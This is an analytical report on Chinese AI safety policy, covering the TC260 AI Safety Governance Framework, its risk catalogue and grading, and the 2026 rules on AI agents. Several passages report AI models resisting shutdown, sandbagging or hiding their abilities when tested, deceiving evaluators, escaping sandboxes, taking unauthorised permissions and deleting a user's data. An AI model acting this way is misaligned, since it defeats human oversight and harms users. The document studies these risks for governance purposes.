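# Chinese proposals for AI guardrails and the security risks they address

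## Background: who writes AI rules in China and what a guardrail is

In AI policy, a guardrail is any rule, standard, technical safeguard or agreement meant to keep an AI system's behaviour or use within set limits. Chinese officials use the equivalent term, 安全护栏, more narrowly, for the protective layer inside a product. In September 2026 Wang Zhiwei, who works at a technical centre of China's internet regulator, said these guardrails still lacked regular professional testing, according to China National Radio's website (*《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面*, 2026). Foreign analysts tend to use the wider sense. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes technical standards as a way to put guardrails around AI without burdensome new regulation.

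Some technical terms recur in the Chinese debate. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. An AI agent is a system that plans and carries out tasks using software tools, with limited human direction. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can run or modify it, whereas outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Loss of control means that an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop it or reverse what it does. Some fear this could happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems and each improvement helps produce the next. *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) reports that the computer scientist Gao Wen, who has briefed China's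 Politburo on AI, warned of that route in a 2021 paper.

### One word for safety and security

English distinguishes safety, the prevention of accidents, from security, the protection against hostile acts. Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) notes that Xi Jinping also uses the word to include national security. For the Chinese Communist Party, national security includes the stability of its own rule.

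The national standard for chatbots and similar services has "security" in the English title its Chinese drafters gave it. Translators at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety" because they judged that most of the text concerns accidents. Both readings have some support in the text. *Cybersecurity Technology* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025) requires companies to check their models for backdoors (hidden weaknesses that an attacker can exploit), watch for malicious inputs and reduce factual errors. Companies must also screen for 31 kinds of risky content. The first eight, starting with incitement to subvert state power, violate "socialist core values". The rest cover discrimination, commercial violations, harm to other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The list does not include loss of control.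 A company's test bank needs at least 50 questions for each risk involving socialist core values or discrimination, but only 20 for each of the others.

China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) concludes from this standard that official "AI safety" puts the regime's political security first. The project's researcher Alex Colville found that sample test questions marketed as a supplement to the standard treat Uyghur cultural preservation as a matter of "undermining national unity". Two of three Chinese chatbots named no programmes when asked to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes.

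That is good evidence about the standard but weaker evidence about what *anquan* means in general. In July 2024 a plenum of the Party's Central Committee called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*, and the political reading does not fit that use. Sheehan notes that the clause appears near food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, while a separate section deals with AI-generated content. The Party leadership apparently had large-scale threats to public safety in mind, though it did not specify which ones. Readers have to work out what *anquan* means in each case from the dangers listed around it.

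### Why security comes with development

Official texts on AI rarely mention security without development. The formula comes from a 2015 speech by Xi: "Security is the guarantee of development, and development is the purpose of security." The government's 2024 guide to AI standards uses the phrase "high-quality development and high-level security" in CSET's translation. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state think tank, writes in its *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026) that a "safety core" must sit inside the "development flywheel".

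The formula reflects a belief that backwardness is itself dangerous. Sheehan reports that scholars and policy advisers often repeat an older Party phrase, "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", and American limits on chip exports have given them a concrete example. The formula is probably also convenient, because ministries that promote industry and a regulator that polices content can both sign a text that contains it. It does not settle whether development or security takes priority when they conflict. Qiao-Franco and van Beek find little concern for risk in the policies of 2015 to 2018 and a more cautious tone from 2019. Sheehan and Singer judged in October 2025 that China still gave development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric.

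### The bodies and their powers

China's legislature, the National People's Congress, passes laws, and the cabinet, called the State Council, issues regulations that rank below those laws. Ministries under the State Council write most AI rules. They compete for jurisdiction and co-sign one another's documents.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most influence among them. It regulates and censors the internet. DigiChina's *Behind the Facade of China’s Cyber Super-Regulator* traces how a Party office and a state agency came to share one staff and two names. The Party side serves a commission that Xi chairs. China Media Project places the CAC directly under the Party's propaganda department. Lingua Sinica's *Cyberspace Administration of China* gives a more exact account, in which the CAC answers to Xi's commission and the CAC's director is also a deputy head of the propaganda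 department.

The CAC's Party status gives it more political clout than an ordinary ministry, according to The Diplomat's *In a League of Its Own* (2023). But its national office mainly writes rules and leaves most enforcement to local offices of uneven competence. Companies need the CAC's review before they offer generative AI to the public. It would therefore probably be the body to block a model on safety grounds if China ever did so, according to *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a 2024 survey of government-linked institutions.

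National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260) writes the standards. It belongs to the national standards system and works under the CAC's guidance, but its drafting groups also include companies and universities. Alibaba, Huawei, Baidu, DeepSeek, Tsinghua University and a research institute of the police ministry all helped draft the generative AI standard. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, a commentary from September 2025, argues that the committee lets the CAC keep its influence over AI without issuing new binding law.

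The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial and commercial uses of AI, and includes CAICT, which tests models. The Ministry of Science and Technology oversees research. Both ministries tend to favour looser rules than the CAC does, so it matters which of the three leads on a document. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, takes part when AI affects its plans. The Foreign Ministry presents China's positions to other governments. The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence and counter-espionage service, focuses on foreign threats involving AI. The Party also has its own outlets, the most important of which is *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's theory journal.

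Chinese company executives have less say in AI rules than their American counterparts. Sheehan finds that academics fill the government's advisory bodies and that officials consult them on policy. The most important institutes for AI safety include the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, both state-backed, and Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* describes academics, journalists and company researchers who study foreign debates and bring those arguments into rule-making.

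### The ladder of authority

Because so many Chinese bodies publish documents, a document's weight depends at least as much on its type as on its wording. The types can be roughly ranked, but only those near the top have a strict legal order. Under the *Legislation Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), available in English from China Daily, laws outrank the State Council's administrative regulations, which outrank the rules of single departments.

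The Cybersecurity Law of 2017 is an example of the top level. It binds everyone and provides the legal basis for narrower AI rules, but it isn't evidence that legislators were considering today's models. A general AI law has been slow to come. The State Council listed a draft in its work plans for 2023 and 2024, but Qiao-Franco and van Beek wrote that more pressing economic problems had pushed it aside by April 2025.

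Most of China's binding AI rules are departmental regulations. They include the 2022 provisions on "deep synthesis", which require providers to label deepfakes, and the CAC's 2023 measures on generative AI. The head of the department signs the order that brings a regulation into force, and companies that ignore it risk fines. A department may only implement what a law or the State Council has already laid down, and may not otherwise add to the obligations of citizens or companies. Where the powers of two departments overlap, they must issue the rule jointly or ask the State Council to act, which helps explain why many of these regulations are co-signed.

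A document's title is a poor guide to who issued it or whether it has the force of law. "Measures" and "provisions" may come from the State Council or from a single department. The Library of Congress' *A Guide to Chinese Legal Research* (2014) recommends looking for an order signed by the premier or by the head of a department. A text without one is normally a "regulatory document" and should not have the force of law.

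The 2025 national standard for generative AI carries the prefix GB/T, which marks it as recommended, but it is meant to support the filing of AI services with the authorities. A company that wants to launch a chatbot therefore has a strong reason to follow it, and the standard is a fair guide to what reviewers look for. It is poor evidence of what companies actually do. CSET's *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) expresses doubt about how far they will follow such standards in the rush to build new models.

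Policy opinions come next, such as the State Council's "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025 on spreading AI through the economy and society. Qiao-Franco and van Beek call the State Council's strategic AI documents "wish lists". These documents show ministries and provinces which goals have political backing, and officials who want promotion will take notice. A company cannot violate an opinion as it can a regulation.

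Non-binding frameworks rank lower still. The main example is TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, whose third version appeared on 14 September 2026. The state news agency Xinhua, in *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), credits the drafting to research institutes and companies as well as two bodies linked to the CAC. The framework is useful for predicting later standards, since TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry out the first version within four months of its release.

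The forecast has failed, though, on the gravest risks. In February 2024, a TC260 technical document encouraged companies to consider "long-term risks" from AI, including deception and self-improvement. The committee dropped this passage when it turned the document into a draft national standard three months later, and the final list of 31 risks includes nothing similar. Concerns about catastrophic risks are easier to find in non-binding Chinese documents.

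Leaders' speeches are not law, but they can outweigh most legal rules because officials throughout the system take direction from them. In 2018 Xi told the Politburo that AI must be "safe, reliable and controllable". Sheehan thinks this phrase long referred more to national security and sovereign control over AI than to the technical safety of the systems. Speeches also leave open how their goals will be met. In 2025 the leadership spoke of technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, but did not explain how these would work. *AI Safety in China #20*, a newsletter from the research group Concordia AI, still counted this among the most specific high-level discussions of AI safety mechanisms to date.

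Essays in the Party press carry less authority but often give more detail. After the plenum of July 2024, an official explainer on the AI clause mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. An opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the Central Committee's newspaper, went further and called for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. An essay like this in the *People's Daily* or *Qiushi* is evidence that an argument has become acceptable inside the Party, but not that a decision has been made.

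Scholars' proposals have the least authority. In March 2024 the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences released version 2.0 of a model AI law, which proposes light regulation based on a "negative list". Earlier expert drafts in related fields had very different outcomes, so this one can't reliably predict future law. Scientists' speeches are even weaker evidence, but *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes a fair case for taking them seriously. Most of the scientists it cites spoke in Chinese to Chinese audiences, with no promotion abroad, so they shape the public opinion that the government has to work with.

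Ideas from experts do sometimes reach the top leadership. In 2021 an expert committee of the science ministry published ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control". The norms were non-binding and came from one ministry, and Sheehan cautions that they did not necessarily represent the leadership's view. Two years later Xi put almost the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative.

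Four groups in China propose AI guardrails. Regulators, chiefly the CAC and TC260, list risks and match them with safeguards. The security authorities warn of foreign models and of attacks on infrastructure. Scientists propose red lines, which are capabilities or behaviours that should be prohibited in any AI system. The leadership calls for human control under global rules. Some people belong to more than one group. Xue Lan of Tsinghua chaired the committee behind the 2021 norms, advises the State Council and has co-signed scientists' warnings about human extinction. Carnegie Endowment (2025) names Xue among the leading figures in China's AI safety institute, together with Andrew Yao, the country's only Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

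## The regulators' position: a graded catalogue of risks and safeguards

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the fullest statement of the AI risks that concern Chinese regulators and the safeguards they recommend. The Chinese text is 48 pages long and is followed by an English version. Since the first edition, TC260 has classified the risks, matched technical measures to them, and added governance measures such as tests, rules and a division of duties. The chapters on risks and technical measures have parallel headings, so a developer can go straight from a listed risk to the recommended countermeasure.

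The Framework may mainly serve Chinese diplomacy if TC260 wrote it for foreign governments, but its contents are more likely to become rules if it was written for Chinese companies and ministries. The introduction to version 1.0, which SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) gives in English, is some evidence for the diplomatic reading, since TC260 hopes there for consensus among governments, international organisations and companies. Sheehan and Singer nevertheless concluded that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic use. TC260 released it at China's annual Cybersecurity Week, although the UN General Assembly met only a week later, and some standards that grew out of version 1.0, on labelling AI-generated content, had already taken effect. Version 3.0 came out at the same domestic event, so their conclusion probably still applies.

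### Three versions in three years

Version 1.0 appeared on 9 September 2024. The law firm DLA Piper's summary, *China releases AI safety governance framework* (2024), highlights the text's "people-centered approach" and its "principle of developing AI for good". TC260 considered the text "essential technical guidance", according to China Daily (2024). Geopolitechs called it more of a "declaration", which is probably more accurate, since phrases like these don't tell an engineer what to build. The text did have some substance, including what Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #17* called a "substantial treatment of frontier AI risks".

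TC260 rewrote the Framework a year later because AI had advanced in ways "beyond expectation". *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025) reports that the new preface cited the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and the release of small, efficient open-weight models, which made it much easier to set up an AI system.

By September 2026, AI agents were the main reason for another revision. In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 describes a move from "answering questions" to "performing tasks". It points to better long-range planning, longer memory and agents that work across several applications, and mentions phones with built-in agents as a sign of how ordinary the technology has become. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at the China University of Political Science and Law, told state television that the yearly revisions showed China governing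 AI in "small, quick steps" (小步快跑). The interview appears in *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) on the Hangzhou news site 杭州网.

### The five principles

Before it states its principles, TC260 sets out some general aims. It calls the promotion of AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务) and makes risk prevention the "starting point" of governance. It also promises to study common guidelines for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI, which suggests that the committee doesn't think such guidelines exist yet.

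The five principles are:

1. Be inclusive and prudent to ensure safety. Regulators should give new products room for trial and error, for instance in sandboxes, which are controlled settings where companies can experiment under supervision. They should act promptly on risks to the public's rights, the public interest, national security, or human survival and development.
2. Govern by risk and stay agile. Regulators should grade risks, fit the measures to the grade and keep adjusting them as the technology changes. The drafters call this "running alongside" (随行伴跑).
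3. Combine technology with management. Model developers, service providers and users should each have clear responsibilities.
4. Cooperate across borders. TC260 wants a widely accepted global framework soon, and names the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes, as a place to work on it.
5. Ensure trustworthy application and prevent loss of control. China should build up laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control.

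Only the fifth principle names a specific danger, AI agents whose behaviour gets out of control. The others could apply to almost any new technology. The first principle does mention human survival, but lists it last among four interests that regulators should protect.

### Three classes of risk

TC260 bases its three classes of risk on three ways of looking at AI. As information technology, AI has flaws in its models, data and hardware, which create inherent risks. As a tool, it is open to mistakes, overuse and malicious use, which create application risks. As a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, it can disturb society, the environment and ethical norms, and might even escape human control. TC260 calls these derivative risks.

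The catalogue lists 17 inherent risks. Four concern models: they hallucinate, their safety training may not work, attackers can insert malicious instructions into their inputs, and they may behave unexpectedly. The entry on safety training describes faults in both open-weight and closed models. Three more risks concern algorithms, which can be opaque, biased or unreliable in unfamiliar conditions.

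Data accounts for seven entries, more than any other group. Most are familiar, such as leaked personal information and poisoned training data, which an attacker has altered to corrupt the model. A less obvious one is synthetic data, which AI systems generate. If developers mix it into training sets without checking it, models can lose rare information, represent the real world less accurately and amplify earlier errors. The remaining three entries concern computing infrastructure and supply chains. A flaw or backdoor in a chip, for example, could let an attacker steal a model's trained parameters or hijack a training run.

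These technical headings also cover political censorship, though this is not obvious. TC260 warns that attackers might push a model past its guardrails to produce "illegal information" (违法信息), and it expects unsuitable training data to have the same result. In China that term covers banned political speech as well as ordinary crime. An engineer who protects a chatbot against malicious instructions is therefore protecting both users from fraud and the Party from criticism. Sheehan and Singer expected content control to remain the top priority in China's binding AI rules, even as TC260 paid more attention to large-scale dangers.

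The application risks begin with AI agents, which also have their own nine-page appendix, and with embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines. TC260 describes several ways an embodied system can go wrong. Glare or deliberate interference can mislead its sensors. A model's invented facts can cause a wrong movement, which might injure someone in a factory or an operating theatre. People may become emotionally dependent on a machine that cares for them. Where many machines work together, as in an automated warehouse, one machine's failure can spread to the others.

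TC260 had not given agents and embodied AI separate headings before. Wen explains the change in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), an edited English version of the television interview. Wen says that people moved real-world activities online in the internet era, and that what agents do online can now also have physical effects. Wen calls this a structural shift in governance. It is at least a good reason to stop treating AI mainly as a source of text and images, as China's earlier rules on deepfakes and chatbots did.

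Accounts differ on when the class of derivative risks first appeared. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, dates it to version 2.0, whereas Geopolitechs describes it as part of version 1.0. The disagreement seems to be mostly about headings, since version 1.0 already mentioned employment and AI systems that seek power, but TC260 only later grouped such effects into a separate class.

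Version 2.0 is much more specific about jobs than version 1.0, which referred only vaguely to changing views of employment. As Jiang quotes it, TC260 wrote of "a marked decline in demand for traditional labor" as capital, technology and data gained importance. It also warned that a disorderly rush to build computing centres was using up electricity, land and water, and that AI could upset established ideas about work, childbirth and education. Sheehan and Singer add a concern that people who rely on AI tools may lose the ability to learn and do research independently. Even without malicious users, these harms could follow from AI that works well and sells widely, which is what Chinese industrial policy aims for.

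### How loss of control became a present problem

TC260 has warned about loss of control since 2024, but each version treats it differently. Version 1.0 described it as a future possibility. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), TC260 could not rule out AI one day acquiring outside resources, copying itself, becoming self-aware and seeking external power, eventually competing with humans for control. TC260 did not explain how AI would get from a chatbot to that point.

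Version 2.0 kept the scenario and added that sudden, unexpected "leaps" in AI intelligence might trigger it. This makes the danger harder to manage, since a leap could happen while regulators are still waiting for warning signs. Version 2.0 was also the first to include the principle of "preventing loss of control", along with an appendix on trustworthy AI. Sheehan and Singer note that human control comes first in that appendix, which reserves the final decision for people at critical stages of an AI system. For extreme situations, TC260 suggested "one-click control" and circuit breakers, which cut off a system automatically.

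Chinese experts saw these additions as a real change of direction. According to Jiang, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Lab wrote on the CAC's website that the goal had moved from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, which Wang called a "major leap" in the logic of governance. Hong Yanqing, a cybersecurity professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, thought the Framework had brought existential risks into policy, including weapons of mass destruction and AI with uncontrollable behaviour. The Straits Times reports that an interpretation on the regulator's website also discussed AI "breaking loose".

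These commentaries show that the CAC was willing to publish talk of threats to human survival under its own name, but they are weaker evidence of what it plans to do. Wang works at one of China's main AI safety institutes and has reason to stress the parts of the text that call for safety work. A speaker on ChinaTalk's podcast *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* gave a more cautious reading of official thinking before Anthropic's Mythos model appeared in 2026. The speaker said AI safety had risen much higher on the government's agenda, but officials "haven't made up their mind" about it.

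In version 3.0, TC260 describes loss of control partly in the present tense. The preface says that AI "already" shows signs of recursive self-improvement and of speeding up its own development. TC260 asks whether the pace and direction of the technology will exceed what humans can foresee and control, but says only that this calls for attention and vigilance.

A more concrete change is in the list of inherent risks, where the fourth entry covers models that break rules to complete a task, take permissions and resources without authorisation, deceive their evaluators, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. In a box beside it, TC260 describes cases from industry reports. Some models kept working after a user told them to shut down. Others noticed that they were in a test and deliberately did worse or covered up what they had done. Some also broke out of their isolation and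 intruded into real systems to improve their scores.

TC260 names no models or developers, but The Straits Times reports two incidents from the summer of 2026 that look similar to what it describes. In July, OpenAI agents escaped and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. In August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got around a sandbox at the British AI Security Institute. If TC260 had these incidents in mind, it was describing a problem that Chinese and American developers share.

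The consequences TC260 lists in the box are more modest than a struggle with humanity for control. They include safety limits that stop working, models that avoid human intervention, and abuse of system permissions. Developers can test for these now, which they could hardly have done for self-awareness, and by placing them near the front of the catalogue TC260 treats them as defects in current products. Its introduction to the three classes still counts the older concern, escape from human control, among the derivative risks.

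### Cyberattacks, weapons knowledge and blocked supplies

The cyber risks in version 3.0 fall into three groups. TC260 first describes the spread of attack skills. Someone with little technical knowledge can now start a complex attack with instructions in ordinary language, or even build an autonomous cyber weapon and pass it on. This makes attacks larger, longer and harder to notice.

TC260 also fears that traditional security systems could fail. They use fixed rules and samples of past attacks to look for known patterns, but AI lets an attack adapt as it goes. TC260 adds that uneven progress in AI upsets the balance of cyber capabilities. The text names no countries here, but the concern is easy to connect with the State Security Ministry's warnings about American models.

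The remaining danger is an attack that no human ordered. An agent with a legitimate task may break a rule along the way, form an intention to attack and carry it out by itself. TC260 expects serious cases to cause large security incidents without warning. The risk grows when agents can access networks, run programs and change files, and developers have done too little to restrict and monitor them. TC260 reports that, in research and tests, advanced models have repeatedly completed multi-step simulated attacks, broken the limits of the test environment and connected to outside networks.

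A case like this falls partly under safety and partly under security, because the developer sees an accident and the victim sees an attack. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, which is useful here because the same regulators and standards can deal with both sides. Such a case also makes deterrence less effective. The threat of punishment may deter a criminal or a foreign government, but here there was no attacker to threaten.

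TC260 has also become more specific about weapons. Version 1.0 mentioned knowledge of nuclear and biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs, and version 2.0 explains how AI might spread it. Developers train models on broad collections of text, which may include basic knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Some systems also use retrieval-augmented generation, which means the model looks up documents before it answers. Jiang quotes TC260's fear that terrorists or extremists could use such systems to "design, manufacture, synthesize and use" these weapons, and so weaken existing arms controls. The passage also lists missiles.

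Sheehan and Singer call this perhaps the most detailed acknowledgment by the Chinese government that AI training takes in knowledge with both peaceful and military uses. One countermeasure in version 2.0 is to keep sensitive weapons data out of the training set. That should limit how much of this data a model memorises, but it does much less about retrieval, because a model with clean training data can still find a dangerous document if its search tool has access to one. Developers would need to restrict the tool as well.

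The supply-chain entry in version 3.0 is different in kind. TC260 accuses "individual countries" of using technological monopolies and export controls to build barriers to development and maliciously block the global AI supply chain. TC260 sees a serious risk that companies will lose access to chips, software, tools and services as a result. It names no country, but American limits on chip exports are the obvious target.

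TC260 lists this complaint among the inherent risks of the technology, next to faulty components and backdoors. An American engineer would probably find that odd, since export controls are a political decision and a model doesn't become unsafe because its maker can't buy more chips. The classification makes more sense under the concept of *anquan*, which treats dependence on a hostile supplier as a weakness of the system. The entry also complicates diplomacy, because American officials who might agree with TC260 about terrorists or rogue agents will find their own policy listed as a risk in the same catalogue.

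### How the grading works

TC260 introduced a grading system in version 2.0 to help regulators decide how strictly to treat a given product. SESEC lists the five levels as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious risk. The grade depends on the setting in which an AI system is used, how intelligent it is and how widely it is used. Version 3.0 keeps these three factors and devotes its first appendix to the principles of grading.

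Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot to tell visitors its opening hours. Its risk should be low because the setting is harmless, the system only answers simple questions, and few people use it. If the clinic then connects the chatbot to patient records and asks it to suggest doses of medicine, the setting changes because a wrong answer could injure someone. A grader might then raise the system to moderate or considerable risk.

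Next, the clinic turns the chatbot into an agent that orders medicines by itself. It now has to plan and act, which should count towards its level of intelligence if graders include autonomy, as TC260's concern about agents suggests they would. Finally, a provincial health authority installs the agent in every hospital. One fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone notices, so "major risk" seems a reasonable grade. The safeguards should grow with the risk. Nobody needs to supervise answers about opening hours, but the provincial agent should probably have outside testing, a doctor's approval for dangerous orders and a quick way to shut it down.

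Both the example and the grading system leave some room for argument. Sheehan and Singer describe the version 2.0 grading as "relatively high-level and a bit bureaucratic". Neither they nor SESEC reports a formula for combining the three factors, so two graders could reasonably disagree about a very capable system with few users. TC260 intends others to fill in the details. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a national standard on grading, and it wants sector regulators to adapt the system. A health regulator, for example, could then decide what makes a medical agent a major risk.

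The grading system has a larger gap for the most dangerous models. Two of its three factors, the setting and scale of use, only describe products that people already use, and the planned national standard concerns AI "applications". Several of the cases in TC260's own box happened earlier, during testing. A very capable model inside a laboratory has no customers and no public use, so those two factors would make it look harmless, and only its level of intelligence could raise its grade. Regulators could solve this by letting an extreme score on one factor decide the grade, but that isn't a natural step in a system that starts from applications.

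### What TC260 wants companies and regulators to do

Many of the safeguards depend on testing. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which helped draft version 3.0, told state television that testers should adjust the content and scope of their tests as the technology changes, and test throughout a system's life (report on the China National Radio site 央广网). He described a process in which companies assess their own systems, third parties verify the results, and regulators re-examine or spot-check them.

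Checks by the company, the outside assessor and the regulator are better than a single check, provided that they can fail independently. If all three run similar tests, a model that recognises a test and hides its abilities may give each of them the same false impression. TC260 seems aware of this problem, because it says that such behaviour challenges the validity of safety evaluations.

China also has fewer testers and tools than this scheme needs. Wang Zhiwei, the CAC official who pointed out the lack of regular guardrail tests, admitted in the same state television report on 央广网 that regular tests were also missing for contaminated training data and for backdoors in open-source components. Wang also wanted better rules for cases where AI threatens both data security and personal privacy. These remarks suggest that many of TC260's checks are still goals.

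According to The Straits Times, China has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic advocates. Chinese standards let developers hire outside assessors, and they describe a role for outside researchers in testing and auditing open models. But a hired assessor may see less than a monitor who works at the company every day, especially when the worrying behaviour occurs before a product's release.

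Li says regulatory sandboxes leave companies room to make mistakes and correct them, and TC260 wants them to be "flexible, dynamic, and controllable". A hospital could, for example, try out an ordering agent on a few wards while the regulator watches, before anyone decides on general rules. "Sandbox" also means the isolated computing environment in which developers test a model. TC260 reports that models have escaped from such environments, and a regulator's permission to experiment does not prevent this.

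Monitoring, early warning and emergency response should deal with problems that testing misses. *AI Safety in China #23* credits TC260's 2025 guidelines on AI emergency response with laying the "procedural and institutional foundations", but finds that they mention frontier risks only briefly. This is usual in the more practical Chinese documents, which cover data leaks and service failures in reasonable detail but contain little about a model that resists shutdown, even though prepared procedures would matter most in that emergency.

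Other safeguards are more ordinary. For version 2.0, Jiang mentions labels and traceability for AI-generated content. TC260 recommends tools that detect deepfakes where government offices release information or courts collect evidence. China has more experience with such measures than with circuit breakers, and companies know roughly how to carry them out.

TC260 has changed how it divides the duties. Version 1.0 addressed each group of people separately, while SESEC describes version 2.0 as following an AI system through its life cycle. Version 3.0 has guidelines for four stages: research and development, construction and deployment, operation, and use. Developers carry most of the responsibility at the start, service providers in the middle, and users at the end. This makes it harder for a provider to blame the developer for everything, but a company that fills two or three of these roles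 has to read most of the document.

Government departments should write rules and standards and improve monitoring, while companies have the main responsibility and should build safety into design, development, launch, operation and withdrawal. Industry bodies have a smaller role. In a television report reprinted by 央广网, Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance suggested that industry bodies could publish case studies, share news of incidents and bring users and security companies together to write standards. Some of those standards might later become national ones. Sharing news of incidents may be the most valuable of these suggestions, since companies seldom gain by publicising their own failures.

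Going by its table of contents, the Chinese text of version 3.0 devotes about three pages to technical measures against application risks and about one to those against derivative risks, the class that includes both mass unemployment and escape from human control. This is only a rough guide to where the document has most to offer, because page counts don't measure quality, and the fifth principle and the appendix on trustworthy AI also deal with human control. Still, it would be surprising if anyone had a good technical fix for AI's effects on employment.

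### Does the catalogue set priorities?

A company that reads the Framework may still not know which risks to address first. Version 2.0 covered nearly thirty, and Sheehan and Singer thought a key question was how the Party would rank them. It is also unclear when a risk becomes unacceptable. A threshold could, for example, prohibit the release of any model that can complete a certain cyberattack without help. The entries on autonomous attacks and on models that refuse shutdown describe the danger but set no such threshold.

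In the China Daily version of the interview, Wen argues that companies need stronger safeguards when the risks found during innovation are high, and that requirements can be lighter when the risks are lower. Regulators should therefore not look for a fixed balance between safety and innovation, in Wen's view. Wen also rejects the idea that safety holds back innovation, because unsafe innovation can become destructive. The Framework isn't mandatory, but Wen told state television that regulators can use it as a "ruler" (尺子) to measure companies, according to the Chinese text of the interview reprinted by 杭州网.

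This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a permanent limit, because TC260 has had to revise its text every year and a threshold from 2024 might already be useless. But TC260 could set a threshold in each edition and change it a year later, as it already does with the list of risks. Wen's approach also needs defined thresholds, and it needs somebody to measure the level of risk correctly, which is difficult when tests are missing and some models hide their abilities.

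The drafters do set some firm limits. In an interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the interviewer says that version 3.0 prohibits certain acts in downloading and using open-source models. These limits apply to what people do with a model, but limiting what the model itself can do would be more useful against loss of control, which may not depend on anyone misusing the model.

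Other state experts have tried to set priorities. *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, proposes ranking governance measures by three variables, including the severity of the harm. Such a ranking would distinguish a chatbot's factual error from an agent's attack on a power grid, even if both were equally likely. TC260 could adopt a similar method and keep its yearly revisions.

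The general aims of version 3.0 give one clear ranking by calling innovation the "first priority". That may explain the lack of thresholds better than any theory of flexible governance. A fixed limit would sometimes force regulators to stop a Chinese company from releasing its best model, and a standards committee like TC260 is unlikely to use a non-binding text to decide whether they should.

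## Rules for AI agents

Chinese regulators had already written separate rules for deepfakes and chatbots when they turned to AI agents in 2026. Users can check or ignore a chatbot's wrong answer, but they may only learn of an agent's mistaken action after it has happened. At a Chinese computing conference that autumn, Tsinghua University professor Xu Ke described a student who had told an agent to reproduce a software flaw inside a sandbox. The agent tried it on the student's work computer instead and deleted all the data there. *自主性不断增强 AI智能体如何守住安全边界* (李, 2026) takes this as evidence that agents can break through isolation. But the agent may not have needed to, since the student apparently relied on an instruction to keep it in the sandbox while it could still reach the rest of the computer.

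An agent can't do much without permissions, meaning rights to open files, run programs or spend money. In the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026), an official links agents' autonomy and high-level permissions to privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became a craze in China in early 2026, illustrates these risks. It can run system commands, read files and operate a browser, according to a guide by the industry alliance AIIA (2026). 环球网's *为何要给“会干活的AI”立规矩?* (2026) adds that misleading instructions can get such agents to launch cyberattacks.

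The government is also promoting the agents it wants to restrain. The State Council wants more than 70% adoption of agents and new smart devices by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. According to survey data that Xinhua cited in November 2026, the share of Chinese companies using agents rose from 17.3% at the end of 2024 to 40.3% in the first half of 2026. Zhong Xinlong, a researcher at the CCID research institute, told Xinhua that privacy leaks, unauthorised actions and loss of control were holding back wider use. Rules that reduce these risks would therefore help the government reach its targets.

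### The Implementation Opinions of May 2026

On 8 May 2026 the CAC, the NDRC and the MIIT issued the Implementation Opinions on the Standardized Application and Innovative Development of Intelligent Agents. The agencies define agents as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and execute autonomously. Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* includes an English translation of the Opinions.

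Of the 38 numbered items, 19 describe uses that the agencies want to encourage, including factory scheduling, medical diagnosis, court paperwork and "public opinion guidance". Ten cover safety, oversight and self-regulation. The other nine cover research, technical standards, open-source software and marketing. These proportions suggest that the document is an industrial policy with safety conditions.

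The most important of those conditions is item 6, which sorts decisions by who may take them:

- Some decisions belong to the user alone.
- An agent may take others once the user has authorised it.
- An agent may take the rest by itself.

Users have the right to know what an agent decides by itself, and they keep the final say over those decisions. The agent must stay within the user's authorisation. The agencies ask for clear boundaries but do not classify any specific decisions, so it remains open whether an agent may make a payment, delete a file or approve a loan.

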